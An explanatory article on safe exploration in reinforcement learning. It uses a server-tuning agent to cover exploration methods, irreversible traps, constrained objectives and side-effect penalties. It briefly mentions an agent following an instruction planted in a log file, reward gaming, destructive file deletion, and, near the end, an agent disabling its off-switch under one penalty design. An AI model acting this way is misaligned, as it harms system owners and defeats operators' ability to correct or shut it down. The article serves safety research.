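# Letting a learning agent explore a real system without wrecking it

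## How a learning agent explores, and what it can break

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, improves by trial and error. The agent takes an action, receives a number that scores the result, and over time shifts towards the actions that scored well. Nobody gives it the right answers in advance, so it has to explore, which means taking some actions with uncertain results to learn from them. A bad choice in a simulator or video game loses some points, but on a live system (the real machine, plant or service in use) it can crash a process, wear out a part or erase somebody's files.

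Safe exploration is the problem of keeping that damage within limits while the agent still learns. It arises wherever engineers use online learning, which means learning from actions on a system while it is in use. The problem first arose with robots and industrial plant, but it also arises with cloud servers and language models that have access to a command line.

### An agent that tunes its own server

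For example, an agent might run on a web server and tune it, taking one action a minute. The owner wants the server to answer requests in about 100 milliseconds and to use as little electricity as possible. Each minute the agent reads the processor's clock speed, the free memory, the number of background jobs and the average response time, which together make up the state. It then picks one of eight actions: raise or lower the clock speed by a step, enlarge or shrink the memory cache, start or stop a background job, delete temporary files, or do nothing. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose the next action from what it has observed.

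The score for each minute is the reward. *K8S Power Irrigation* (2026) describes a learning system that sets processor frequencies for cloud services. The system's reward rises as the response time nears its target, and once the service meets the target, a further term favours low clock speeds and penalises high ones. Suppose the server's owner copies this, with a power term worth +0.5 at the low clock, 0 at medium and −0.5 at high. At the medium clock, responses take 90 milliseconds, which is 10% off the target, so the agent earns 1 − 0.10 + 0 = 0.90. At the low clock, they take 98 milliseconds, which is 2% off, so it earns 1 − 0.02 + 0.5 = 1.48. The low clock is the better setting, but the agent can't know that until it tries it.

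The standard model of such a world is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Count-Based Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (Martin, Narayanan S. and colleagues, 2017) gives the usual definition: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving between states under each action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ. The agent starts without knowing the probabilities or the rewards. It looks for the policy with the highest expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁ is the next reward and r₂ the one after. The discount factor matters for safety because damage that takes a month to show hardly affects this sum. With γ = 0.99 and one step per minute, a reward 100 minutes away counts for about 37% of its value, and a reward a month away counts for practically nothing.

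*SOL* (Wang, Berger and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent like this, built for servers in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Once a second, it sets a customer's virtual machine to run at 1.5, 1.9 or 2.3 GHz. Its state is based on the current frequency and the number of instructions the processor completes per second. The agent uses Q-learning, a method that estimates the future reward for each action in each state and updates the estimate after every step. On a workload with bursts of activity, a clock fixed at top speed performed 13% better than the agent but drew twice the power.

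### Two ways to explore

An agent that always takes the action with the best average so far can get stuck on a mediocre setting. Suppose the server runs at the medium clock, for a reward of 0.90 a minute, and the agent has tried the low clock only once, while a backup was running. Responses took 220 milliseconds, the service missed its target, and the reward was 1 − 1.20 = −0.20. The agent's readings do not include the backup, so the bad minute counts against the low clock. Since −0.20 is below 0.90, the agent never tries the low clock again, and it forgoes 0.58 of reward every minute from then on.

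The simplest fix is to act at random a small share of the time, a rule called ε-greedy. Each minute the agent draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below ε, say 0.1, it picks one of the eight actions with equal chance. Otherwise it takes the action with the best average. It then updates the average for the action it took. Over the 1,440 minutes of a day, this yields about 144 random actions, or 18 of each type. The low clock comes up roughly every 80 minutes, and two ordinary minutes at 1.48 raise its average to 0.92, just above the medium clock's. So the agent should find the better setting within about three hours. It will also delete temporary files about 18 times that day, regardless of what earlier deletions did. Wang and colleagues use this rule with the same 10% share, which at one decision a second is around 8,640 random choices a day.

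A more efficient method adds a bonus for rarely tried actions. As Martin and colleagues explain, the agent counts how often it has taken action a in state s, writes that count as N(s, a), and adds β/√N(s, a) to the reward it expects. The constant β sets how strongly novelty counts. With β = 2, and leaving aside effects on later minutes, four of the server's actions might compare like this:

| Action | Average reward so far | Times tried | Bonus | Total |
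|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave everything alone | 0.90 | 400 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Stop a background job | 0.70 | 25 | 0.40 | 1.10 |
| Lower the clock | −0.20 | 1 | 2.00 | 1.80 |
| Delete temporary files | none | 0 | unlimited | goes first |

The agent tries the low clock again almost immediately, and the bonus shrinks as the count grows. The agent also wastes fewer steps than under ε-greedy, because it skips actions that neither earn much reward nor teach it much. But the same bonus also leads the agent straight to the one action it knows nothing about.

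The bonus also counts toward the value of later states, so an agent may take several steps in a row to reach unfamiliar conditions. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) suggests that exploration that follows a coherent plan could do more harm than random moves.

A large system such as a server almost never returns to exactly the same state, so nearly every state's visit count would be zero. Martin and colleagues therefore estimate novelty from features that states share. Suppose the agent tracks three yes-or-no features and has seen the same combination three times. Under the simpler of their two counting rules, the agent gets a bonus seven times as large for reaching a state that differs in all three features as for reaching one that differs in a single feature. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) applies bonuses of this type to the training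 of language models.

A pull towards odd combinations of settings is a worry on a real operating system, because such combinations cause much of the trouble. In *TuxBot*, Liargkovas, Franke and colleagues (2026) watched an automatic tuner, MLOS, adjust eight Linux settings on a busy cache server. MLOS does not use count bonuses, but it does vary each setting as a separate number. Ten seconds in, 99% of requests finished within 1.43 milliseconds. At 25 seconds that limit had risen to 68 milliseconds, more than 47 times worse, although every setting was within its permitted range. Throughput had dropped by only about 7%, so an operator watching throughput alone might have missed the problem. The service recovered, but latency rose sharply again after the tuner set the processor's minimum speed above its maximum.

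### What counts as learning

The clock-speed agent in *SOL* changes its own parameters as it acts. The estimates behind its choices can differ from one day to the next, so a test on Monday is only limited evidence of how the agent will behave on Tuesday.

Liargkovas and colleagues took a different approach with TuxBot, which tunes up to 41 Linux settings using a language model whose parameters never change. TuxBot instead changes the text the model receives: recent actions, the measurements that followed, and summaries of earlier runs that the system stores and retrieves. Any language-model agent (a language model that acts through tools such as a command line or a browser) learns this way when the results of its earlier commands inform its later ones. The learning lasts as long as the session or the notes do. An operator can read and delete the notes, which is harder to do with a table of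 numbers or a neural network.

A fixed model can also try things without carrying anything forward. *Towards Agentic OS* (2025) describes a naive attempt to have language models write a scheduler, the part of an operating system that decides which program runs next. Writing a basic one took 33 minutes and cost $6, and the result often made performance worse. If no trace of that attempt reaches the next one, the model has not learned, and in the strict sense it has not explored either. The bad scheduler does the same harm to the computer whether or not the model learns from it. A fixed model may be worse in one respect, since it can repeat the same mistake every day.

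When someone is deciding whether to let an agent run, what it can do matters more at first than whether it learns. The server agent has only eight actions, but Liargkovas and colleagues warn that a model with an open terminal can issue arbitrary commands, combine them unsafely and alter parts of the host unrelated to its task.

### What can break

The most familiar kind of damage is to the host, such as killed processes, full disks, and exhausted memory. A restart often repairs it, but not always quickly. In one of the *TuxBot* tests, on a search workload, other tuners pushed the service into a state where queued requests kept it slow for the rest of the session. Undoing the bad setting does not clear the backlog. If an agent runs on the machine it tunes, an action that uses up the memory may also stop the agent before it can reverse the action.

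Equipment fails more slowly. Overclocking can shorten the life of hardware, as Wang and colleagues note, and it also raises power use. The wear builds up over months, so no single minute at high speed looks harmful. The discount factor gives losses that far ahead almost no weight, and restarting the system doesn't reverse the wear.

A single action can destroy data. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) imagines a software agent that is told to bring disk use below 90% and does so by deleting irreplaceable documents that nobody had backed up. That agent plans from complete information and never experiments, so learning doesn't cause the loss, but an exploring agent with a delete command could do the same by chance.

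Some of the damage harms outsiders. For the server, these are the people waiting for a page and other customers whose programs share the hardware. Robots can injure people. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gives the example of a factory arm that flails at random when training starts and could hit nearby workers.

### Trial, attack and bad reward

Suppose the owner of the server finds a directory missing. The agent may have deleted it while trying out an unfamiliar command. It may have followed an instruction that someone planted in a log file. Or its reward may have increased with free disk space and not depended on keeping the files. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, treats safe exploration, robustness to adversaries and reward gaming as separate problems, and they have different remedies.

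If an agent already knew exactly what every action would do, it would have no need for trial and would cause no harm that way, but a bad reward could still lead it to do harm. Amodei and colleagues define a wrong objective as one that leads to harmful results even with perfect learning and infinite data. *TuxBot* contains a mild example. When a database tuner optimized plausible processor statistics instead of response time, the slowest responses took twice as long as when it optimized response time.

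Unlike an agent exploring at random, an attacker is trying to cause harm. If one command in a thousand is catastrophic, random exploration reaches it about once in a thousand tries, whereas an attacker goes directly to it. A check that catches 99.9% of harmful commands therefore helps a great deal against random exploration, but may help very little against an attacker who can keep searching for the ones it misses.

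Ordinary malfunctions can also cause harm. When Wang and colleagues broke their agent's model on purpose so that it always chose the top speed, power draw on a disk-bound workload rose by 268% without their safeguards and by 18% with them. The causes of harm also overlap. If the server's reward has no term for wear, the agent can shorten the processor's life while exploring and still record a success.

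### Origins of the problem

Much of the vocabulary comes from industrial control. In *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues studied the control of gas turbines. At high output a turbine's combustion chamber begins to hum, and strong humming damages it. The researchers called a transition between states fatal if its reward fell below a set threshold, and a state supercritical if no policy could guarantee avoiding a fatal transition from there. They pointed out that random and ε-greedy exploration are inherently unsafe because any random choice could be fatal. They proposed estimating the safety of each action before taking it and keeping a backup policy that leads the plant back to a safe state.

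In their simulated turbine, the current reward is a poor guide because the turbine may look healthy when it is already too late to prevent failure. At high fuel levels, each step multiplies the humming by twice the new fuel level, and the controller can cut fuel by only 0.05 at a time. From a level of 0.9, it needs eight steps to reach 0.5, where the growth stops, and by then the humming has grown almost tenfold. The method explored this simulation without a fatal transition and collected enough data to learn the best possible policy, but the simulation had only two state variables and three actions, making it far simpler than a real plant.

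García and Fernández (2012), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, extended the work to parking a car, balancing a pole, hovering a helicopter and running a business, all with continuous states and actions. The central difficulty, they point out, is that an agent exploring at random without prior knowledge must visit a bad state before it can label the state as bad, and the visit itself may do the damage. Their method starts with a controller that is already safe and varies its actions slightly.

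Amodei and colleagues brought the question to a wider audience in 2016, as one of five practical problems in preventing AI accidents. They observed that even a little prior knowledge can make exploration much safer. For example, someone who wants to learn about tigers can tell that buying a book is safer than buying a tiger. Engineers had often managed with hard-coded rules, such as making a robot helicopter climb whenever it came too close to the ground. Such rules work when there are few hazards and the designers know them all. Amodei and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone could list every hazard for an agent that runs a power grid.

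## Why exploration without limits ends in damage

Suppose the server's owner has overlooked a hazard. The agent acts at random 5% of the time, and one random action in 200 puts the server into a trap, a state from which no sequence of actions leads back to normal operation. The risk per action is then 0.05 × 1/200 = 0.00025, or one in 4,000. At one action a minute, the agent has about a 70% chance of avoiding a trap for a day (0.99975^1,440) and about an 8% chance of avoiding one for a week. For a 99% chance of avoiding one for 30 days, the risk would have to fall to about 2.3 in 10 million per action, less than a thousandth of its present level.

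A novelty bonus makes this worse: with 200 untried commands, one of them fatal, the agent reaches the fatal one within 200 minutes.

### Exploring less over time

The agent could explore less as it gains experience. Write p₁ for the risk on the first action, p₂ for the risk on the second, and so on. If the risks are independent and all below 1, the chance of surviving for ever is (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…, and this product is above zero only if p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … adds up to a finite number. It isn't enough for the risks to shrink towards zero. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … eventually passes any limit, while 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never passes 1.65. For the server, with one random action in 200 still fatal, the difference looks like this:

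| Share of random actions in minute t | Average number in 30 days | Survives 30 days | Survives a century | Survives for ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 2,160 | 0.002% | practically 0 | 0 |
| 1/t | 11 | 95% | 91% | 0 |
| 1/t² | 1.6 | 99% | 99% | 99% |

The agent in the last row is safe because it hardly explores. It takes one or two random actions in its entire life, so it will probably never find out that the low clock is better.

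That agent also loses the usual guarantee of learning. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, states that SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning, finds the best policy on the condition that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. An ε-greedy agent can meet this condition if ε shrinks slowly enough, but under the 1/t² schedule it eventually stops taking random actions. If a fixed share of random actions is fatal, any schedule that keeps exploring at random forever has a total risk that grows without bound. The agent can avoid this only if the fatal share falls fast enough, which means it has to stop trying some actions.

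### Why the standard guarantees leave traps out

Trying everything infinitely often is also impossible if the environment contains a trap, because an agent that falls in can never return to the states outside. Theorists therefore usually assume that the environment is ergodic, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other. *Transfer in Reinforcement Learning via Regret Bounds for Learning Agents* (2022) explicitly assumes that "it is always possible to recover when taking a wrong action once".

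"Ergodic" also has a stricter sense. *REGAL* (Bartlett and Tewari, 2012) calls an environment ergodic only if every policy, however poor, eventually reaches every state from any starting state. It calls an environment communicating if, for any two states, some policy leads from one to the other. A server whose settings are all reversible is communicating but not ergodic in this strict sense, because a policy that never raises the clock speed can't return to the high-clock states after leaving them. The looser condition is the one that matters for safety, because it already rules out traps.

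The assumption enters the mathematics through regret, the total reward an agent forgoes compared with the best policy. For communicating environments, Bartlett and Tewari cite an algorithm whose regret after T steps is at most about D × S × √(A × T), ignoring constants and logarithms. S is the number of states and A the number of actions. D, the diameter, is the average number of steps the best route takes between the two states that are hardest to connect. Running the server four times as long only doubles this bound, so the average loss per minute shrinks towards zero. If recovering from the worst crash takes an hour, D is about 60. If the worst crash is permanent, there is no route back, so D is infinite and the bound is useless.

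A better algorithm would not help. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives an example with two buttons and two possible worlds. In one world, the left button leads to a reward of 1 per step forever and the right button to 0 forever; in the other, the rewards are swapped. The agent cannot undo its first press, whatever it learns later. An agent that presses left loses a full point per step in one of the worlds, and an agent that tosses a coin loses an average of half a point per step in both.

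### One machine and the average of many

"Ergodic" has a second meaning, which matters to someone who owns one server rather than ten thousand. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) calls a reward process ergodic if the average over many runs equals the average over a single, endless run. Standard reinforcement learning maximizes the average over many runs.

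One example is a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses one for each time step. The direct route takes 10 steps through a crowd, where there is a 1% chance per trip that somebody destroys the robot. A detour takes 20 steps and is safe. The direct route earns more on an average trip, about 89 points against 80, but a robot that always takes it has only a 37% chance of surviving 100 trips and earns about 8,900 points on average before it is destroyed. A robot on the detour passes that total on its 112th trip. Averaged over many robots, the detour's running total is higher from the 23rd trip on. Discounting can hide this advantage. An agent that values each trip at 0.9 times the one before would still choose the crowd.

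A single run can also go badly without any trap. In a second example, an agent stakes all its wealth on each of a series of coin tosses, gaining 50% on heads and losing 40% on tails. Starting from 100, it has 225, 90, 90 or 36 after two tosses. The mean is about 110, but three of the four outcomes are losses. After 100 tosses, the mean is about 13,000, while the typical agent has about 0.5 left. Baumann and colleagues report that agents trained on this game with PPO, a widely used algorithm, also tended to lose money.

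An operator with thousands of interchangeable servers might reasonably accept a policy that wrecks a few, as long as the failures are independent and the average is good, but an operator with a single server gets only one run. Baumann and colleagues review three methods that aim for long-run growth in a single run. All three do better on the coin game, but researchers have so far tried them only on simple tasks such as balancing a pole. Changing the objective also doesn't identify which untried actions are fatal.

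### An agent that has to try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) conclude in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that if an agent is certain to learn well even without the assumption of ergodicity, then, under one further condition, its own exploration will destroy or incapacitate it.

"Learning well" here means asymptotic optimality, which Lattimore and Hutter defined in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011). An agent has this property if, whatever world it is in, it eventually acts as well as possible from its current position. In the strong version, the gap between the agent's expected future reward and the best achievable shrinks to zero. In the weak version, only the average of that gap over time has to shrink to zero, so the agent can keep running experiments that lose reward if they become rarer. Cohen and colleagues require asymptotic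 optimality in every computable environment, meaning every world whose probabilities a computer program can calculate. That includes worlds that change over time and worlds that never return to an earlier state.

The criterion compares the agent only with the best policy from its current position, so an agent can meet it even after destroying the system. If the agent wipes the server's disk and every later reward is 0, the best possible policy from there also earns 0, so the gap is zero and the agent counts as optimal. *AIXIjs* (2017) concludes that one should take the criterion "with a grain of salt". Regret is a stricter measure because it compares the agent with what was possible from the start. Agents designed for low regret in ergodic worlds were already well known to fall into traps where traps exist, and the new result is that pursuing even the weaker criterion leads to ruin.

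The further condition is the "No Heaven" assumption that, in the true environment, the agent's expected future reward never approaches the maximum. The agent may occasionally receive perfect rewards, even infinitely many of them, but it can't receive near-perfect reward forever. The server meets this condition because its reward at the low clock stays at 1.48, slightly below the maximum of 1.50.

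The strong version is proved by contradiction. Suppose the agent has run some sequence of commands 50 times, with poor results, and never runs it again. Now imagine a second world identical to the real one, except that the 51st run brings perfect rewards forever. A program can describe this world, so the agent must do well in it. But because the agent never makes the 51st run, it has the same experience in both worlds and behaves the same way in both. It therefore keeps passing up perfect rewards in the second world, so it isn't asymptotically optimal. The same argument works for any number of runs and any sequence a program can specify, so the agent has to repeat every such sequence infinitely often, in every recognizable situation that keeps coming up.

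Some of those sequences are dangerous. If running the server at top speed for half an hour with the fan off has a 1% chance of destroying the processor, the processor has a 5% chance of surviving 300 such runs, and that chance approaches zero as the runs continue. Cohen and colleagues state that, with probability 1, any event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if, from some time on, the agent no longer gets recurring, recognizable opportunities to cause it with at least some fixed probability. For the weak version, the opportunities may continue, but not at a steady rate.

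Cohen and colleagues describe an agent as incapacitated if its own destruction becomes inaccessible to it. They reason that a capable agent in the real world can normally destroy itself, so losing that ability entails a great loss of ability overall. They also note that this doesn't hold for a chess program, which could never destroy itself. The server agent may be closer to the chess program. If none of its eight actions can ruin the machine, destruction is inaccessible from the start, and the theorem is satisfied without any harm. The result is therefore a strong argument against giving an exploring agent unlimited access, but a much weaker one against letting it adjust a few harmless settings.

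### How much applies to real agents

*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* proves that no computable agent can be asymptotically optimal across all deterministic computable worlds, so no real program meets the theorem's first premise. Ordinary ε-greedy agents also fall short because, as Cohen and colleagues point out, an agent that explores with probability 1/t can miss effects that show up only at very long, growing intervals. But the dilemma still arises in the two-button example, which needs only two worlds. A designer who can't tell in advance which button is the trap must choose between pressing one and learning nothing.

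A designer could also give up asymptotic optimality. AIXI is a theoretical agent that weighs all computable worlds by how probable it considers them and maximizes expected reward. It may decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified version. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, and the agent assigns a 50% probability to that step never coming. At the start, trying the uncertain action is worth about 0.59, so the agent tries it. After a failed attempt at step 100, another try is worth at most about 0.46, so the agent sticks with the certain 0.5.

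Wei Dai replied to Cohen's post about the paper, *curiosity killed the cat and the asymptotically optimal*, by asking why the lesson wasn't simply to build agents like that. Cohen answered that how much such an agent explores depends entirely on its prior, the probabilities it starts with, and that almost any behaviour is optimal under some prior. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* shows that with an unlucky prior, AIXI may predict only a third of the bits in a sequence correctly, which is worse than guessing, and never experiment with anything else. This kind of agent can avoid the theorem's conclusion, but how safe it is depends on its prior.

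Real agents also run for a limited time, and the theorem puts no bound on when destruction occurs. Asymptotic optimality doesn't constrain behavior over any finite period, so an agent could be perfectly cautious for ten years and still have the property. The 1/t agent in the table is certain to be destroyed eventually, but it has a 91% chance of lasting a century. For someone who plans to switch the agent off after a month, the useful number is the sum of the risks over that month, which is already far too high at a constant 5% of random actions.

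Prior knowledge is probably the best answer to the theorem. Another commenter objected that people know the laws of physics won't change tomorrow, so they don't need to test everything. Cohen replied that more realistic uncertainty still forces a choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction. Rohin Shah, in a summary for the *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of AI safety research, agreed with the paper's main point but argued that some exploration is safe. Someone trying a new food may not know whether they will like it but still be quite sure it isn't poisonous. Similarly, the server agent may not know which of two clock speeds earns more but still be quite sure both are safe, because the manufacturer has approved them.

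Shah's argument seems right, but the agent can't get that kind of confidence from its own trials. For the agent to have a 99% chance of surviving 30 days with 5% random actions, no more than about one random action in 215,000 can be fatal. At 72 random actions a day, it would need about 24 years without an accident to establish that rate with 95% confidence. The knowledge has to come from elsewhere, such as the manufacturer's limits, tests on a copy or a person who knows the system. Cohen advises leaving exploration to a person or some other trusted party, and the paper proposes an agent, Mentee, that does so.

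## Deciding what counts as damage and how much to allow

To limit damage, we first have to define it relative to some baseline. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, call an agent harmful if the world has less value with the agent than it would have without the agent. This includes minor damage, such as a robot knocking over a vase, so they add a second, much lower reference point, the value of a world whose state has nothing to do with what people want. The closer an agent brings the world to that point, the more of people's past work it has undone. If the server earns 0.90 a minute without the agent and would earn nothing with random data on its disk, an agent that earns 0.81 has undone 10% of the server's value.

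That scale works for judging a whole deployment, but an engineer also needs a test for single actions. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) starts from a list of outside components, such as databases, security permissions and messages to third parties. An action has a side effect if it changes one of them, compared with doing nothing, and the agent can't easily reverse the change on its own within an agreed time and cost. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions more finely. Reading the free memory changes nothing, and raising the clock speed has an exact inverse. Stopping a job halfway has no exact inverse, but the agent can make up for it by running the job again. Deleting the only copy of a file can't be undone or made up for.

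The simplest way to discourage damage is to subtract reward for it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that an agent with a penalty of 100 for collisions may still collide if it expects to gain more than that elsewhere. The server's low clock gives 0.58 more reward per minute than the medium one. With a discount factor of 0.99, that gain is worth 58 in total, so the agent would accept a one-off penalty of 50.

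### Ways to write the limit down

The usual remedy is to count damage separately from reward. A constrained Markov decision process assigns each step a cost as well as a reward, and limits the total cost a policy may accumulate. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) proposed constrained learning as the standard formalism for safe exploration in *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning*.

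For the server, let c be the number of requests that fail in a minute and C the total for the day. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven ways to limit quantities like these. The main ones appear below, along with a limit based on returning to a home state.

| Limit | Formula | What it still permits |
|---|---|---|
| Average total cost | E[C] ≤ 25 | A terrible day, if enough other days are good |
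| Chance of any violation | P(any unsafe state in the day) ≤ 1% | A violation of any size, one day in 100 |
| Total cost on every day | P(C ≤ 25) = 1 | All 25 failures in the same minute |
| Cost at every step | P(c ≤ 20) = 1 for each minute | 28,800 failures a day, at 20 a minute |
| Return to a home state | P(return to normal operation) ≥ 99% | Any harm from which the server itself recovers |

Limiting the average damage is the most popular choice because damage then adds up just as reward does. An algorithm can maximise reward minus λ times damage, raising the weight λ while damage is over the limit and lowering it while damage is under. The owner only has to choose how many failed requests to allow, and the algorithm finds λ.

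But a limit on the average can allow a rare disaster. A policy that causes no failures on 999 days and 25,000 on one day averages exactly 25 a day, so it meets the limit. A policy that causes 26 failures every day breaks the limit, although most owners would prefer it. *SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) calls this "expectation myopia". One remedy is to cap the average of a function that grows faster than the cost C, such as C². With C², a steady 25 failures a day scores 625, and the policy with the disaster scores 625,000. Another remedy is to cap the conditional value at risk, which is the average over only the worst runs. Over the worst 1% of days, the policy with the disaster averages 2,500 failures.

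These measures don't help if the disaster hasn't happened yet. There is a 37% chance that a thousand days under that policy will include no bad day, and then every estimate is zero. Chemingui and colleagues try to avoid estimating rare events directly. They compare the observed costs with a reference distribution that the designer considers acceptable, and when the two differ too much, the algorithm ignores reward and optimizes only for lower cost. This made violations rarer and milder in their simulations. But the check still depends on observed costs, and it treats all totals above the limit as equal, so 26 failures count the same as 25,000.

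A cap on the chance of any violation would reject the disastrous policy if the owner set the cap below one day in 1,000. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) use this kind of cap in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* for robots, which should complete a whole task without hitting anything. They point out that it isn't equivalent to a cap on average cost, although a suitable average cap can guarantee it. The chance of at least one unsafe minute in a day never exceeds the expected number of unsafe minutes that day, so keeping the expected number below 0.01 keeps the chance below 1%. This average cap can be much stricter than necessary. If every crash lasts an hour, it allows one crash in 6,000 days instead of one in 100.

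Because small daily risks add up, the limit must also name the period it covers.

If the total must stay within the limit every day, the agent can track what remains of its cost budget, the total damage it may cause over a stated period. Once 22 of the day's 25 allowed failures have occurred, the agent must not restart a service if that could drop five requests. Wachi and colleagues prove that checking each step against the remaining budget is equivalent to limiting the total. Their version allows discounting, which is risky for damage because it gives later failures less weight. With a discount factor of 0.99 a minute, an unused budget of three failures grows to about 33 in four hours. A damage limit should normally count every failure in full.

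Most systems need several of these limits at once. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of drones in a communications network. The limit on collisions applies at every step, the limit on delays applies over a window of time, and the battery reserve requirement applies over the whole mission.

### Keeping a way home

An owner can also require that the agent is always able to get back to normal. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, worked this out for environments that are not ergodic. Their agent doesn't know how its world works, but it has a belief, which assigns a probability to each way the world might work. It leaves a home state and explores under an outbound policy. At a random time T, someone recalls it, and it switches to a return policy. The outbound policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy for which

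E[P(the agent gets home from its state at time T)] ≥ δ.

The expectation E averages over the worlds the agent believes possible and over the states it might be in when recalled. With δ = 0.98, the agent may accept a 2% chance of never returning home.

The safety of a state or action can depend on what the policy does next and how often, so a simpler rule that lists forbidden states or actions won't always work. Moldovan and Abbeel give a small example in which two policies begin with the same action and pass through the same state. One then alternates between two actions and is safe at a level of 0.8, while the other repeats a third action and is certain to end in a trap.

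The server has the same problem. Suppose each minute at top speed has a one in 10,000 chance of ruining the processor. A policy that uses top speed for one minute has a 99.99% chance of leaving the processor intact, but one that uses it continuously for 30 days has only a 1.3% chance. A list can only forbid top speed, which rules out both policies, or allow it, which lets both through.

The agent also has to know which way leads back. If the route home is on the left in half of the possible worlds and at the top in the other half, one always exists, but the agent may still choose wrongly. Averaging the worlds into a single model doesn't solve this. Suppose a crashed service always restarts in 90% of the possible worlds and never restarts in the other 10%. In the averaged model, each attempt has a 90% chance of success, so the chance that at least one of three attempts works appears to be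 99.9%. The real chance stays at 90%, however often the agent tries. Moldovan and Abbeel criticise earlier methods, including the turbine method of Hans and colleagues, for relying on a best estimate and ignoring how uncertain it is.

The exact definition is hard to compute with. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Their proof uses 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether any combination of true and false values makes a logical formula true, and turns the formula into a map. Each clause becomes a row of three locations, and the agent must pass through one location in every row to get home. The agent can pass through a location only if the matching variable is true, and it considers every combination of true and false equally likely.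 It has some chance of getting home only if some combination makes the whole formula true, so a method for deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists would also solve 3SAT.

Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that a computer can check. They plan with the averaged model but add a negative correction to the value of each action:

σ(s, a) = Σ E[min(0, P(s′) − p(s′))]

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. P(s′) is the chance of reaching s′ in one possible world, and p(s′) is its average over all of them. The more an action's chances differ between worlds, the larger the deduction. For the restart that works in 90% of worlds, σ is −0.18 per attempt, which lowers the estimated chance of recovery to 80%. The method thus errs on the safe side, doubling the estimated risk of failure in this case. The planner first finds the best return policy, then the most informative outbound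 policy that meets the limit. It repeats both calculations after every step.

They tested this on a simulated Mars rover that could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5, so it could easily enter a crater and never get out. The terrain was a real area of 2 by 1 kilometres, divided into 20-metre squares, and the rover had 15,000 steps to survey it. The results show how much the rover reduced its uncertainty about the terrain, measured as entropy:

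| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| 90% | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| 70% | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |
| None | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |

The rover without a limit learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover with a 98% requirement but no correction for uncertainty did just as badly. So a safety limit helped exploration in this terrain. But among the rovers with a limit, those that took more risk learned more, though few operators would accept a 30% chance of losing a real rover. A requirement of 100% was impossible to meet.

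An agent can still cause harm even if it can return to its starting state. For example, it could send a false alarm to every customer and then fully restore the server. The basic definition also sets no time limit on the return, although Moldovan and Abbeel mention a stricter version that does.

### Penalising damage that nobody has listed

No owner can list every possible harm, so side-effect penalties are meant to cover the unlisted ones by penalising change in general. At each step the agent receives r − β × d, where r is the ordinary reward, d measures how far the world has moved from some baseline, and β is the weight on the penalty.

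Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure change by what the agent can no longer bring about:

d = (1/N) × Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(now; s), 0)

The sum runs over all N states s of the environment. R(x; s) is 1 if the agent can certainly get from x to s and 0 if it never can. In the discounted version, R is lower for states that take longer to reach.

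Suppose the server holds two files with no backups, which the agent can delete but not restore. There are four possible states: both files, only the first, only the second, and neither. From the state with both files, the agent can reach all four. After deleting one file it can reach only two, so d = 2/4 = 0.5. After deleting both it can reach only one, so d = 3/4 = 0.75. A cruder rule based only on whether the original state is still reachable would give the maximum penalty in both cases, so an agent that had deleted one file would have no reason to spare the other.

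Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, look at goals instead of states. Their method, attainable utility preservation, uses a set of extra reward functions. For each of them the agent estimates Q(a), the most it could still earn after action a, and compares this with Q(∅), the most it could earn after doing nothing:

penalty = λ × Σ |Q(a) − Q(∅)| / Σ Q(∅)

In the example, there might be one extra goal for each of the two files, to serve that file, and each goal might be worth 10. Deleting one file changes the total by 10 out of 20. With λ = 0.67, the penalty is 0.67 × 10/20, or about 0.34, so the agent would not delete the file for a gain of 0.3.

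The extra goals don't have to be well chosen. Turner and colleagues drew them at random, and as few as five were enough to prevent side effects. They tested their agents in five small grid worlds with hazards such as a crate that the agent could push into a corner and never get out. An ordinary learner did damage in three of the worlds, while an agent that planned with the new penalty and a perfect model of the world passed all five.

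Their penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses because an agent that disables its off-switch loses no ability and gains a great deal compared with being switched off. A version that penalised only losses did disable the switch. However, Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains can also hinder useful change.

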